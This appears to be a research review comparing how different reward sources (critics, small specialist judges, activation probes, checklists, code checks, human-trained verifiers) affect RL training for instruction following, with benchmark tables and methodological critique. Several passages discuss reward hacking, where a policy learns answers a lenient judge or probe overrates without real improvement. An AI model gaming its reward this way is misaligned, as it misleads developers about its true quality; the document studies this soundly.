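A critic that judges a fixed set of answers well may still make a poor reward, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Three studies from 2026 tested this by training the same policy several times with different sources of reward. Wen and colleagues used IF-CRITIC, which explains every verdict. In *TinyJudge*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues used specialist judges of about 0.6 billion parameters that give verdicts without explanations. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained only a small classifier on the internal activations of an unchanged model.

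### IF-CRITIC as a reward

Wen and colleagues created 18,500 instructions by having DeepSeek-R1 add constraints to requests from real applications. For each request, they drew two to five kinds of constraint from a list of 54, and DeepSeek-R1 combined them, for example as a chain of steps or a condition. One request, to explain how people build a machine-learning model, became a request for five stages with a cooking analogy in each, no formulas or code, and a specified symbol before every sub-step.

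The policies were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wen and colleagues trained each with DPO, using the best and worst of 10 sampled answers, and with GRPO, using groups of 32. The rewards came from IF-CRITIC, from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters.

Three benchmarks measured the results. Multi-IF consists of three-turn conversations with constraints that a program checks. CFBench has 1,000 instructions with many types of constraint, and SysBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt. GPT-4o scored the answers to CFBench and SysBench, and the table gives the percentage of instructions for which it judged that the answer met every constraint.

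| Reward | Qwen: Multi-IF, turn 3 | Qwen: CFBench | Qwen: SysBench | Llama: Multi-IF, turn 3 | Llama: CFBench | Llama: SysBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.41 | 46 | 35.72 | 56.84 | 32 | 37.32 |
| DPO, Skywork | 53.15 | 53 | 38.60 | 60.59 | 38 | 47.53 |
| DPO, QwQ-32B | 56.82 | 50 | 41.32 | 62.97 | 41 | 46.97 |
| DPO, IF-CRITIC | 57.73 | 52 | 44.84 | 64.13 | 41 | 49.04 |
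| GRPO, Skywork | 51.90 | 50 | 44.48 | 58.59 | 42 | 59.96 |
| GRPO, QwQ-32B | 52.60 | 54 | 59.28 | 64.40 | 44 | 62.32 |
| GRPO, IF-CRITIC | 58.76 | 59 | 66.80 | 65.05 | 50 | 66.40 |
| Larger model, same family (32B or 70B) | 63.12 | 55 | 66.44 | 66.78 | 52 | 62.52 |

Wen and colleagues report nine measures for each of the four combinations of policy and training method. IF-CRITIC produced the best policy in 31 of these 36 comparisons, tied for the lead in three and lost two. Both losses were to Skywork under DPO, by one point on CFBench with Qwen and by less than a tenth of a point on one SysBench measure with Llama.

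IF-CRITIC's largest lead came on the third turn of Multi-IF after GRPO on Qwen, where its policy scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained with QwQ-32B. In the other three combinations of model and training method, the lead on that turn was only 0.7 to 1.2 points. On the first turn, the lead under GRPO was more consistent, at 3.3 points for Qwen and 3.2 for Llama. Wen and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so chance could explain leads of about a point, and perhaps part of the largest one.

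The leads under GRPO were mostly bigger on CFBench and SysBench, but those scores come from GPT-4o, which is itself a judge. Trained with GRPO and IF-CRITIC, the small Qwen model matched or beat Qwen2.5-32B on both of these benchmarks, yet it stayed 4.4 points behind on the third turn of Multi-IF. The training may have helped more with soft constraints, which Multi-IF leaves out. Or GPT-4o may miss some of the same faults as the critic, in which case the policy could keep those faults without losing points.

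Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO works better than DPO, which holds throughout SysBench and for most of CFBench. On the third turn of Multi-IF, however, the result depends on the reward. With Skywork, GRPO ended below DPO for both policies, and with QwQ-32B it ended 4.2 points below DPO for Qwen. With IF-CRITIC, GRPO ended about a point above DPO for both policies. A possible reason is that a judge's consistent errors can build up under GRPO, because it keeps sampling from a policy that the reward has already changed, while DPO here learns from one batch of answers sampled before training.

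The critics' accuracy on this kind of instruction is consistent with the training results. EvalCritic draws its instructions from the same pool as the training runs. When shown the whole checklist, IF-CRITIC flags an estimated 77 percent of the broken constraints in EvalCritic, compared with 56 percent for QwQ-32B. Wen and colleagues do not state whether QwQ-32B saw the whole checklist in the training runs. Prompting it with one item at a time would have made it stricter but led it to reverse more rankings.

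The GRPO run that used QwQ-32B to train Llama also collapsed after 300 steps, and the policy began to produce long stretches of repetitive, meaningless text. Each batch held 32 instructions, so the policy had seen about half of the training set by then. Wen and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its IFEval score, which should have kept the collapsed model out of the table. Multi-IF extends the kind of constraint used in IFEval to conversations, so this selection probably inflates the Multi-IF scores of all the GRPO runs slightly.

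Wen and colleagues suspect that Skywork favours long answers, which may explain its weak results. Policies trained with it under GRPO gave much longer answers, and Qwen's scores on the first two turns of Multi-IF fell slightly, from 76.14 to 75.28 and from 61.65 to 61.12. Skywork also works without a checklist, so its results do not show how a scalar model would compare with a critic that had the same information.

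Wen and colleagues report that training with IF-CRITIC does not harm performance on general benchmarks. After GRPO, the average over four tests rose by 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama. All of that gain comes from AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness scored by GPT-4o. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Qwen solved four fewer than before and Llama five fewer. Training with QwQ-32B reduced HumanEval scores more for both policies, while training with Skywork left Llama's HumanEval score unchanged and gave Llama its highest general average. These changes are small and come from single runs, but they suggest a slight loss in programming ability.

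QwQ-32B and Skywork-Reward-V2 both date from 2025, and stronger judges have appeared since. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, ranked answers far better than QwQ-32B on IF-RewardBench. The runs are evidence that IF-CRITIC provides a better reward than an open judge more than twice its size, in under a third of the time per GRPO step. They don't show how it would compare with a leading judge of 2026.

### When judged constraints add nothing

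Zeng and colleagues began by testing whether rewards from a judge help at all. Their training data, VerInstruct, has 22,000 instructions, and 77.7 percent of its constraints are soft. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the hard constraints alone, scored by code, on the soft ones alone, scored by Qwen3-32B, and on both together. They then repeated the comparison with three other policies. The table gives the average over five instruction-following benchmarks:

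| Policy | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

Training on soft constraints alone helped every policy, but less than training on hard ones. Adding soft constraints to the hard ones made almost no difference, with two small gains and two small losses. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favours the hard-only runs. On CFBench, which also has soft constraints, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 51 when trained on both kinds and 49 when trained on hard constraints alone. This result does not match Zeng and colleagues' statement that hard-only training also does better on CFBench.

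The soft-only run received higher rewards during training than the hard-only run but produced a weaker policy. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. But the two runs were scored on different constraints, and a lenient judge gives high rewards from the start, so higher rewards alone are not good evidence of hacking.

### Overlooked violations

To find out why the judges helped so little, Zeng and colleagues had three specialists label answers to 200 CFBench instructions and measured the judges' precision:

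| Judge | Soft, whole checklist | Soft, one at a time | Hard, whole checklist | Hard, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.3 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.2 | 83.9 | 80.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 74.5 |

A program reached 96.0 on the hard constraints. Zeng and colleagues conclude that judges miss violations when checking several constraints at once. The effect was large for Qwen3-32B and small or absent for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

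This seems to contradict the IF-CRITIC study, which found that reasoning models such as QwQ-32B do slightly better with the whole checklist. The two results are compatible if precision here refers to "met" verdicts, because that precision falls when a judge passes broken constraints but barely changes when it fails constraints that were met. QwQ-32B's estimated error rates on EvalCritic give a precision of about 88 percent item by item and 84 percent with the whole checklist, a drop similar to the one Zeng and colleagues measured. On this reading, both studies found QwQ-32B more lenient with the whole checklist, but in the IF-CRITIC study it also wrongly failed fewer constraints, which raised its average F1.

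Newer evidence suggests that the size of the effect depends on the judge and the task. Peng and colleagues also put several rubric items into one call when judging research reports, and accuracy rose slightly for some judges and fell slightly for others. They found that a prompt requiring rubric items to be explicitly and completely satisfied brought large gains for two open judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, and smaller changes for stronger ones. Better prompt wording may therefore reduce some of the leniency of untrained judges without a new model.

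### TinyJudge's specialist judges

TinyJudge narrows the judging task by keeping only three of seven categories of soft constraint and training a separate judge for each. *Style* constraints cover tone and persona, *structure* constraints cover the logical layout of an answer, and *semantic* constraints require or exclude certain content, for example by asking for an explanation of how to tidy up computer code that uses pruning a bonsai as a metaphor.

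Zeng and colleagues chose these three categories by training one policy on each of the seven and comparing the policies' CFBench scores. The three best policies scored 49 or 50, against 44 before training and 47 after training on all seven categories. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these three categories are more fundamental patterns. Another explanation is that the rejected categories are harder to judge by reading, since they include requirements such as a 15-word limit on sentences or three paragraphs of equal length. CFBench was also one of the final tests, so this choice gives TinyJudge a small advantage there.

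To train the specialists, Gemini-3.0-Pro added a soft constraint to each request, three smaller models wrote answers, and Gemini marked each answer as meeting the constraint or not. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-0.6B per category to produce the verdict directly. During GRPO, code checks the hard constraints and the specialists check the soft ones:

total reward = (share of hard constraints met) + (share of soft constraints met)

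This formula gives a single soft constraint as much weight as all the hard ones together. Suppose an instruction has two hard constraints and one soft one. Answer A meets all three, and answer B misses only one hard constraint, so their correct rewards are 2.0 and 1.5. If the judge wrongly fails A on the soft constraint, A's reward drops to 1.0 and B scores higher. Under the ordinary checklist reward, the same mistake would leave the two tied at 0.67. An inaccurate judge of soft constraints can therefore distort what the policy learns about hard ones.

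The published results make it possible to separate the effects of TinyJudge's choices. All the policies in this table started as Qwen2.5-7B, and code scored the hard constraints in every run:

| Judge of the soft constraints | Soft categories | IFEval | CFBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | 72.46 | 44 | 58.2 |
| None, hard constraints only | – | 80.78 | 49 | 64.9 |
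| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | seven | 78.37 | 51 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | three | 79.48 | 49 | 64.2 |
| One fine-tuned 4B model | seven | 81.70 | 46 | 63.9 |
| One fine-tuned 4B model | three | 80.62 | 53 | 66.8 |
| Three fine-tuned 4B models | three | 82.62 | 55 | 68.8 |
| Three fine-tuned 0.6B models | three | 82.81 | 54 | 68.4 |

With three categories, replacing the large judge with one small fine-tuned model raised the mean by 2.6 points, and splitting that model into three specialists raised it by another 2.0. With all seven categories, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the large judge. The specialists' size mattered little. The 4-billion-parameter versions scored only 0.4 points higher than the smallest ones, and the 1.7-billion-parameter versions scored lower than both, at 67.4. Because scores didn't rise consistently with size, differences of about a point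 are probably noise.

TinyJudge's 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 61.5 across all five benchmarks. The paper's headline gain of about 10 points is relative to the untrained policy, which averaged 51.6. The gain is 4.3 points over training with Qwen3-32B as the judge for the same three categories, and 3.7 points over training with code checks alone. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, the corresponding gains are 4.0 and 3.9 points.

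For the smaller policy, the advantage over Qwen3-32B is 7.8 points on Multi-IF, 4.1 on IFBench and 3.3 on IFEval. These benchmarks check answers with code, so the advantage does not depend on another judge's opinion. The gains are surprising because the specialists judge only soft constraints, but they fit the example above, in which a mistake on a soft constraint outweighs a hard one.

Two gaps in the comparison could account for part of the gain. Zeng and colleagues did not report a run in which Qwen3-32B judged soft constraints one at a time, although doing so raised the model's precision by 9 points in their own test. They also took the final policy from step 400, while the published curves for the runs in their initial comparison stop at about 125 steps. If the runs with large judges ended earlier, some of TinyJudge's lead would come from longer training.

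The reported 12-point improvement in precision compares the 4-billion-parameter specialists, at 0.913, with Qwen3-32B, at 0.795. Gemini-3.0-Pro supplied the labels counted as correct and was also the specialists' teacher, so the figure measures how closely they imitate Gemini. The 0.6-billion-parameter specialists reached only 0.852, but training with them produced an almost equally good policy.

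The specialists added little training time. A hundred steps took about 8 hours with them, compared with 6.9 hours with code checks alone and 23.4 hours with Qwen3-32B. The smaller policy's scores fell slightly on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and writing, while the larger policy's scores rose on all three. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that covering a new type of constraint requires labelling data and training another specialist.

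### A classifier on a frozen model

Xie and colleagues did not fine-tune the language model behind their main judge. It reads a question, an answer and one criterion, and its internal activations at the last token form a long list of numbers, h. A linear classifier, called a probe, turns these into the probability that the answer meets the criterion:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, using yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o. The reward is the weighted average of the probabilities, where a is the importance the rubric gives each criterion:

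reward = (a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ) / (a₁ + … + aₙ)

If three equally important criteria have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is their average, 0.70. Ties are rarer than with yes-or-no verdicts, but the judge outputs no reasons that a developer could inspect.

Xie and colleagues tested the probes on science questions with six to 11 criteria each, so their evidence concerns the content of an answer more than compliance with constraints. They compared three ways of getting a verdict from the same Qwen3 models. The scores are macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels:

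| Model size | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" against "No" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smaller models' written verdicts evidently leave out some of the information the models contain about whether an answer meets a criterion. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too lenient. They wrongly passed a criterion in 33.7 percent of all decisions and wrongly failed one in 4.2 percent, compared with 6.7 and 9.0 percent for the probe. One criterion required an answer about stars to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The answer mentioned only that hydrogen becomes helium, and the written verdict passed it while the probe did not.

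The probe needs few labels. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 with labels for 100 questions and only 0.834 with labels for 1,000. It is less reliable on unfamiliar answers. Its score fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families. A policy's style also shifts during training, which could cause a similar drop.

For the training runs, Xie and colleagues used GRPO on a Qwen3-4B base model, with 1,600 questions and four answers to each. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 reserved questions:

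| Reward | Policy's score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

All the rewards greatly improved the policy. The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe scored higher than the one trained with the larger model's written verdicts, but their intervals overlap widely, and each result comes from a single training seed. GPT-4o supplied the probe's training labels and the final scores, which favours the policy trained with the probe because the probe learned to imitate GPT-4o. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained one in six. This confirms that training improved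 the policy, but Xie and colleagues report no blind human comparison between the policies trained with the probe and with the written verdicts.

The runs establish the saving in time more firmly. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe, compared with 25.0 hours with the written verdicts. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, because judging ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

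Training against the most accurate probe produced the weakest policy. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from near the end of that run. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave almost all of them the maximum reward, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. Because GRPO divides by this standard deviation, such small differences still drive the update, though they are probably meaningless.

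The probe's average reward was 1.000, although GPT-4o gave the same policy only 0.506 on other questions. Xie and colleagues suggest this saturation as a possible cause of the weak policy, but it could also be a result of training, if the policy learned to write answers that the probe overrates. The gap between the reward and GPT-4o's score was 0.27 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and 0.11 for the written verdicts. This suggests that a policy can raise its reward without a matching improvement more easily with probes than with written verdicts, though 32 answers per reward is a very small sample.

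This result also shows a limit to what benchmark accuracy can predict. Wen and colleagues found that judges with higher scores on IF-RewardBench tended to do better in later use, but that use was selecting the best of several finished answers. Selection does not change the policy, so it cannot show how a judge performs once training has adapted the policy's answers to it.

### When a small critic can replace a large judge

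In all three studies, a small critic could replace a larger general judge if it had learned from a stronger model's verdicts on the kinds of constraints and answers it would score during the training run. The advantage comes from those verdicts, not from the critic's small size. Judges without such training passed too many faulty answers in each study, and training on the verdicts reduced this error. A small critic is a less reliable replacement when the task is broader, as shown by TinyJudge's single small model on seven categories and by the probe on answers from other model families.

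The IF-CRITIC and TinyJudge papers differ on how small a critic can be. Wen and colleagues (IF-CRITIC) found critics of about 8 billion parameters too weak, while Zeng and colleagues (TinyJudge) got good results with 0.6 billion. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. IF-CRITIC has to handle every type of constraint, including length, and write an explanation for each item in one pass. TinyJudge checks length with a program and uses specialist models that each give a single verdict on one category of constraint. A developer who needs explanations or wants to cover new constraints without retraining has reason to prefer the larger critic.

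None of the studies used the small critic's own teacher as a reward. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-3.0-Pro and GPT-4o supplied labels, but the training runs compared the critics with open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. These were general models prompted as judges and, in the IF-CRITIC study, the scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. Zeng and colleagues explain that limits on the number of calls make commercial models impractical as rewards during training. The evidence therefore supports replacing an open general judge with a small critic, but it does not show what a developer loses by not using the best judge available.

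The loss may be modest. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) ran a larger comparison, using GRPO with 12 judges chosen from 52 candidates, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Flash. Three separate reference judges scored the policies, so the results depend less on a single evaluator, a weakness of Xie and colleagues' comparison. The paper concludes in its subtitle that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards.

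Developers cannot tell which critic is better from the rewards it gives during training. IF-CRITIC generally gave lower rewards than QwQ-32B because it found more faults, and the policies trained with it were better. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave nearly perfect rewards, but the policy trained with it was the worst in its comparison. It would be more reliable to do a short training run with each critic and score the resulting policies with code where possible, and otherwise with a judge not used in the training.

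## Training runs that compare checklists with other rewards

The runs in the previous section mostly changed the judge and kept the checklist. Other researchers have changed the reward by replacing the checklist with one overall score, using code for part of the checking, or calculating the reward differently from the same verdicts.

### RLCF against scalar reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answered each instruction, which gave answers of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then listed the ways such answers could fail, writing each as a yes-or-no question with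 an importance score from 0 to 100. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the questions are whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. Every checklist also has a general item on answering directly and in a suitable tone.

The checklists then produce training pairs in five steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each instruction.
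2. The 72-billion-parameter model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the average counts.
3. If the model is highly confident that a program can verify an item exactly, it writes the program. A pass is worth 100 and a failure 0, and the item's score is the mean of the program's result and the judge's average.
4. The item scores, weighted by importance, give each answer a total.
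5. The researchers keep the 40 percent of pairs that differ most on at least one item. The answer with the higher total becomes the better one for DPO.

Averaging a program's result with a judge's score cannot reverse the order of two answers on an item if one passes the program and the other fails. The judge would have to score the failing answer more than 100 points higher, which the scale does not allow.

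Viswanathan and colleagues also ran DPO on the same instructions with four other rewards. Two came from scalar reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and the smaller ArmoRM. The other two came from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. For one, the judge rated four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, and for the other it gave 25 overall scores using a prompt nearly identical to RLCF's.

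In the table, IFEval is the mean of its four published scores. FollowBench is the share of answers that meet every constraint, averaged over five levels of difficulty. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare a model's answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4's answers.

| Reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
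| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| 72B judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Viswanathan and colleagues report relative gains of 5.4 percent (3.9 points) on FollowBench, 6.9 percent (6.0 points) on InFoBench and 6.4 percent (3.3 points) on Arena-Hard, though the InFoBench scores in the table imply a gain of 7.7 percent. The gain on IFEval depends on how strict the scoring is. Under the strict score for whole prompts, the policy's score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

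RLCF was the only reward that improved the policy on all five benchmarks, and its policy scored highest on the three with explicit constraints. The paper's title still claims too much, because the policy trained with Skywork scored slightly higher than RLCF's on Arena-Hard and 8.6 points higher on AlpacaEval. Those two benchmarks measure general preference, which scalar reward models learn to predict.

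The scalar models are also better at predicting preferences on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. ArmoRM chose the preferred answer in 96.9 percent of ordinary chat cases, compared with 90.0 percent for the checklist score. But ArmoRM was a worse reward for following constraints, and so was Skywork-Reward-V2 in the IF-CRITIC runs.

Skywork and ArmoRM differ from the RLCF judge in size and training data, and they don't use a checklist. These comparisons therefore show which reward worked better, but not whether the checklist was the reason.

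### How much of the gain comes from the checklist

The run with the 72-billion-parameter judge and one overall score gives a closer comparison, because the judge is the same. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a policy with simpler checklists, which the large model extracted from the instruction without seeing any answers:

| What the 72B judge receives | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
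| No checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Checklist extracted from the instruction | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Checklist written from sample answers | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Training with a simple checklist produced the whole gain on InFoBench and half of the gain on FollowBench. InFoBench also scores answers with a checklist, so its format closely matches the reward. On IFEval, training with the simple checklist left the policy below its starting score of 77.3, and only the checklists written from sample answers raised it above that score.

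People who compared 50 checklists of each kind found that those based on sample answers were more comprehensive than the simple ones and much better at keeping to one requirement per item. If the published scores are percentages of checklists, people rated 90 percent of the checklists based on sample answers well for keeping to one requirement per item, compared with 68 percent of the simple ones.

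Without the programs, RLCF scored 73.8 on FollowBench, so they also account for about 1.5 of the 5.0 points between RLCF and the judge with no checklist. The rest of the gap also reflects the general item and the rule for choosing pairs, which selects pairs with a large difference on a single item. No run separates their effects from the checklist's.

In one example, the judge without a checklist gave the same overall score, 100, to a correct Spanish translation and to an answer that broke off into fragments of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists make a policy attend to the full instruction, citing results on FollowBench's content constraints, which narrow what an answer should cover. RLCF raised the score on these from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8.

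The method was less successful on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no training in following instructions. RLCF raised its FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat reached 55.8. Removing the programs from RLCF raised the score to 55.3, although the programs had helped the instruction-tuned policy.

### Code, a judge, or both

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, divided the checking by type of constraint. Their method, VerIF, uses code for length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B for everything else. They first tested this division on pairs of answers, where the checker had to pick the one that follows the instruction better:

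| Checker | Worse answer breaks hard constraints | Worse answer breaks soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

A random choice would be right half the time, so most of these scores look worse than guessing, probably because a tie counts as an error. A program can't judge tone, for example, so it gives both answers the same score. Dividing the work clearly helps, but even the combined checker failed to pick the better answer in 42 percent of pairs.

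For training, Peng and colleagues built VerInstruct, the set of 22,000 instructions that Zeng and colleagues later used for TinyJudge. A language model read existing answers and listed constraints that they already met. The researchers then added those constraints to the original requests, so at least one answer can satisfy them. Scripts set the length limits based on the length of the existing answer.

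VerIF's reward is stricter than the checklist reward. Code scores the answer 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, the judge scores the soft constraints the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The answer from the first section, which broke only the word limit, would earn 0.5 instead of 0.8.

The researchers trained Tülu 3 SFT, an open model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, with GRPO and several versions of the reward:

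| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

The combined reward worked best on the two benchmarks that code can score. On CFBench, the policy trained without checks on the hard constraints scored one point higher than the one trained with the combined reward. This contradicts the paper's statement that removing any part of the reward makes the policy worse, but a one-point difference between single runs is weak evidence for or against it.

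The second and third rows of results compare code with a judge on the same hard constraints. Code was about 29 points more accurate than QwQ-32B at picking between answers that differ on hard constraints, yet using it improved the trained policy by only 2.0 to 2.8 points. When the judge worked alone, it also had more constraints to check in one call, so the improvement may not come entirely from code's more accurate checking.

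Checking only the hard constraints produced the weakest policy on all three benchmarks, and on CFBench that policy did worse than the model before training. With the same instructions, Zeng and colleagues found that adding a general judge for the soft constraints lowered Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score.

The two studies found similar gains on IFEval from code alone, 6 points in one and 8 in the other. They disagree on what the judge adds, and differences in judge quality may explain much of this. Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, while Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which they found less precise than QwQ-32B on soft constraints. When Peng and colleagues replaced QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, most of the judge's contribution to the IFEval score disappeared. The studies also used different policies and reward formulas, so this explanation remains a guess.

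VerIF also supplies a comparison that the studies of small critics in the previous section lack, between a critic and its own teacher. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's critiques and used it to judge the soft constraints:

| Judge of the soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
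| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72 |
| 7B model trained on QwQ-32B's critiques | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70 |
| The same 7B model without that training | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72 |

The small critic made up part of the difference on IFEval, most of it on Multi-IF and all of it on FollowBench. The policy trained with it still scored about 5 points lower on IFEval and SysBench than the one trained with the teacher. A developer who can afford to use the teacher as a reward may therefore have reason to do so, at least when the small critic learns from unfiltered critiques.

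### Constraints that code cannot check alone

Wen and colleagues object to rewards that depend on code because, they argue, the constraints researchers write for programs to check are too uniform and separate, and leave out the combinations in real instructions. In a combination, a limit may apply to only part of an answer, such as its titles, so IF-CRITIC's filter uses a language model to extract that part before counting.

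VerIF's results do not resolve this objection, because its instructions mostly avoid the difficulty. Its length limits come from the length of a whole answer, and its other hard constraints concern only format and keywords. Peng and colleagues checked the generated scripts by hand and found almost no errors, which they attribute to how simple the scripts are. Code helped most on two benchmarks, IFEval and Multi-IF, which use constraints of the same kind. It gave no clear advantage on CFBench, which covers a wider range.

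The results are therefore compatible with the objection. Code is the better checker when a constraint applies to the whole answer, and VerIF shows that this advantage carries over into training. Neither study ran the direct test, which would train a policy on combined constraints with code as one reward and extraction followed by counting as another. RLCF is a cautious compromise because it uses a program only when the model that writes it is confident that the program can verify the item exactly.

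### A verifier trained on human verdicts

In all the runs so far, the judge was a general model or had learned from one. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human verdicts instead. Meta's AdvancedIF benchmark contains 1,645 conversations, for which experts wrote both the requests and the checklists. It covers single requests with at least six instructions, conversations in which earlier requirements still apply, and system prompts. The researchers kept only requests on which a model had failed. o3-mini judges the benchmark answers, and an answer scores only if it meets every item.

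The training method, rubric-based instruction-following learning (RIFL), starts with a checklist generator. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert checklists, then compared the checklist items it wrote for new requests with the experts' items. The F1 score for matching items rose from 0.639 to 0.790, so the generator still omits some items that experts include or adds some that they don't.

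A second copy of Llama 4 Maverick became the verifier, in two stages. In the first, it learned to reproduce experts' verdicts and their written reasons on about 5,000 requests. In the second, it judged answers to about 14,000 requests, and its reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the experts':

| Verifier | F1 against human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| After training on written verdicts | 0.656 |
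| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

Unlike the training of IF-CRITIC, which used pairs of critiques, the second stage lets the verifier reason in any way that leads to the right verdict. The verifier also learns from human labels, which do not share a teacher model's misreadings. However, people must judge the answers to thousands of requests, and He and colleagues' verifier only matched a model that was already available.

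A third copy of Llama 4 Maverick, trained with this verifier as the reward, improved from 51.4 to 58.1 percent on AdvancedIF and from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Its IFEval score hardly changed, from 89.9 to 90.0.

These gains show that the complete method works better than no further training. He and colleagues did not train a policy with a scalar reward model, and their comparison with the untrained verifier consists of a single example. It is therefore unknown how much the human verdicts help the policy. The benchmark with the largest gain is also the one closest to the training data, because the same vendor supplied the requests for both. Scoring with o3-mini is a safeguard, since the policy was not trained against it. But o3-mini agrees with people no better than the verifier does, and any faults that both miss would not lower the score.

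### Credit for part of a checklist

RIFL does not use the share of items met as its reward. An answer earns 1 if the verifier passes every item and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues compared this all-or-nothing reward with the ordinary checklist reward and with an equal mix of the two:

| Reward | Single requests | Earlier turns | System prompts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
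| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of items met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

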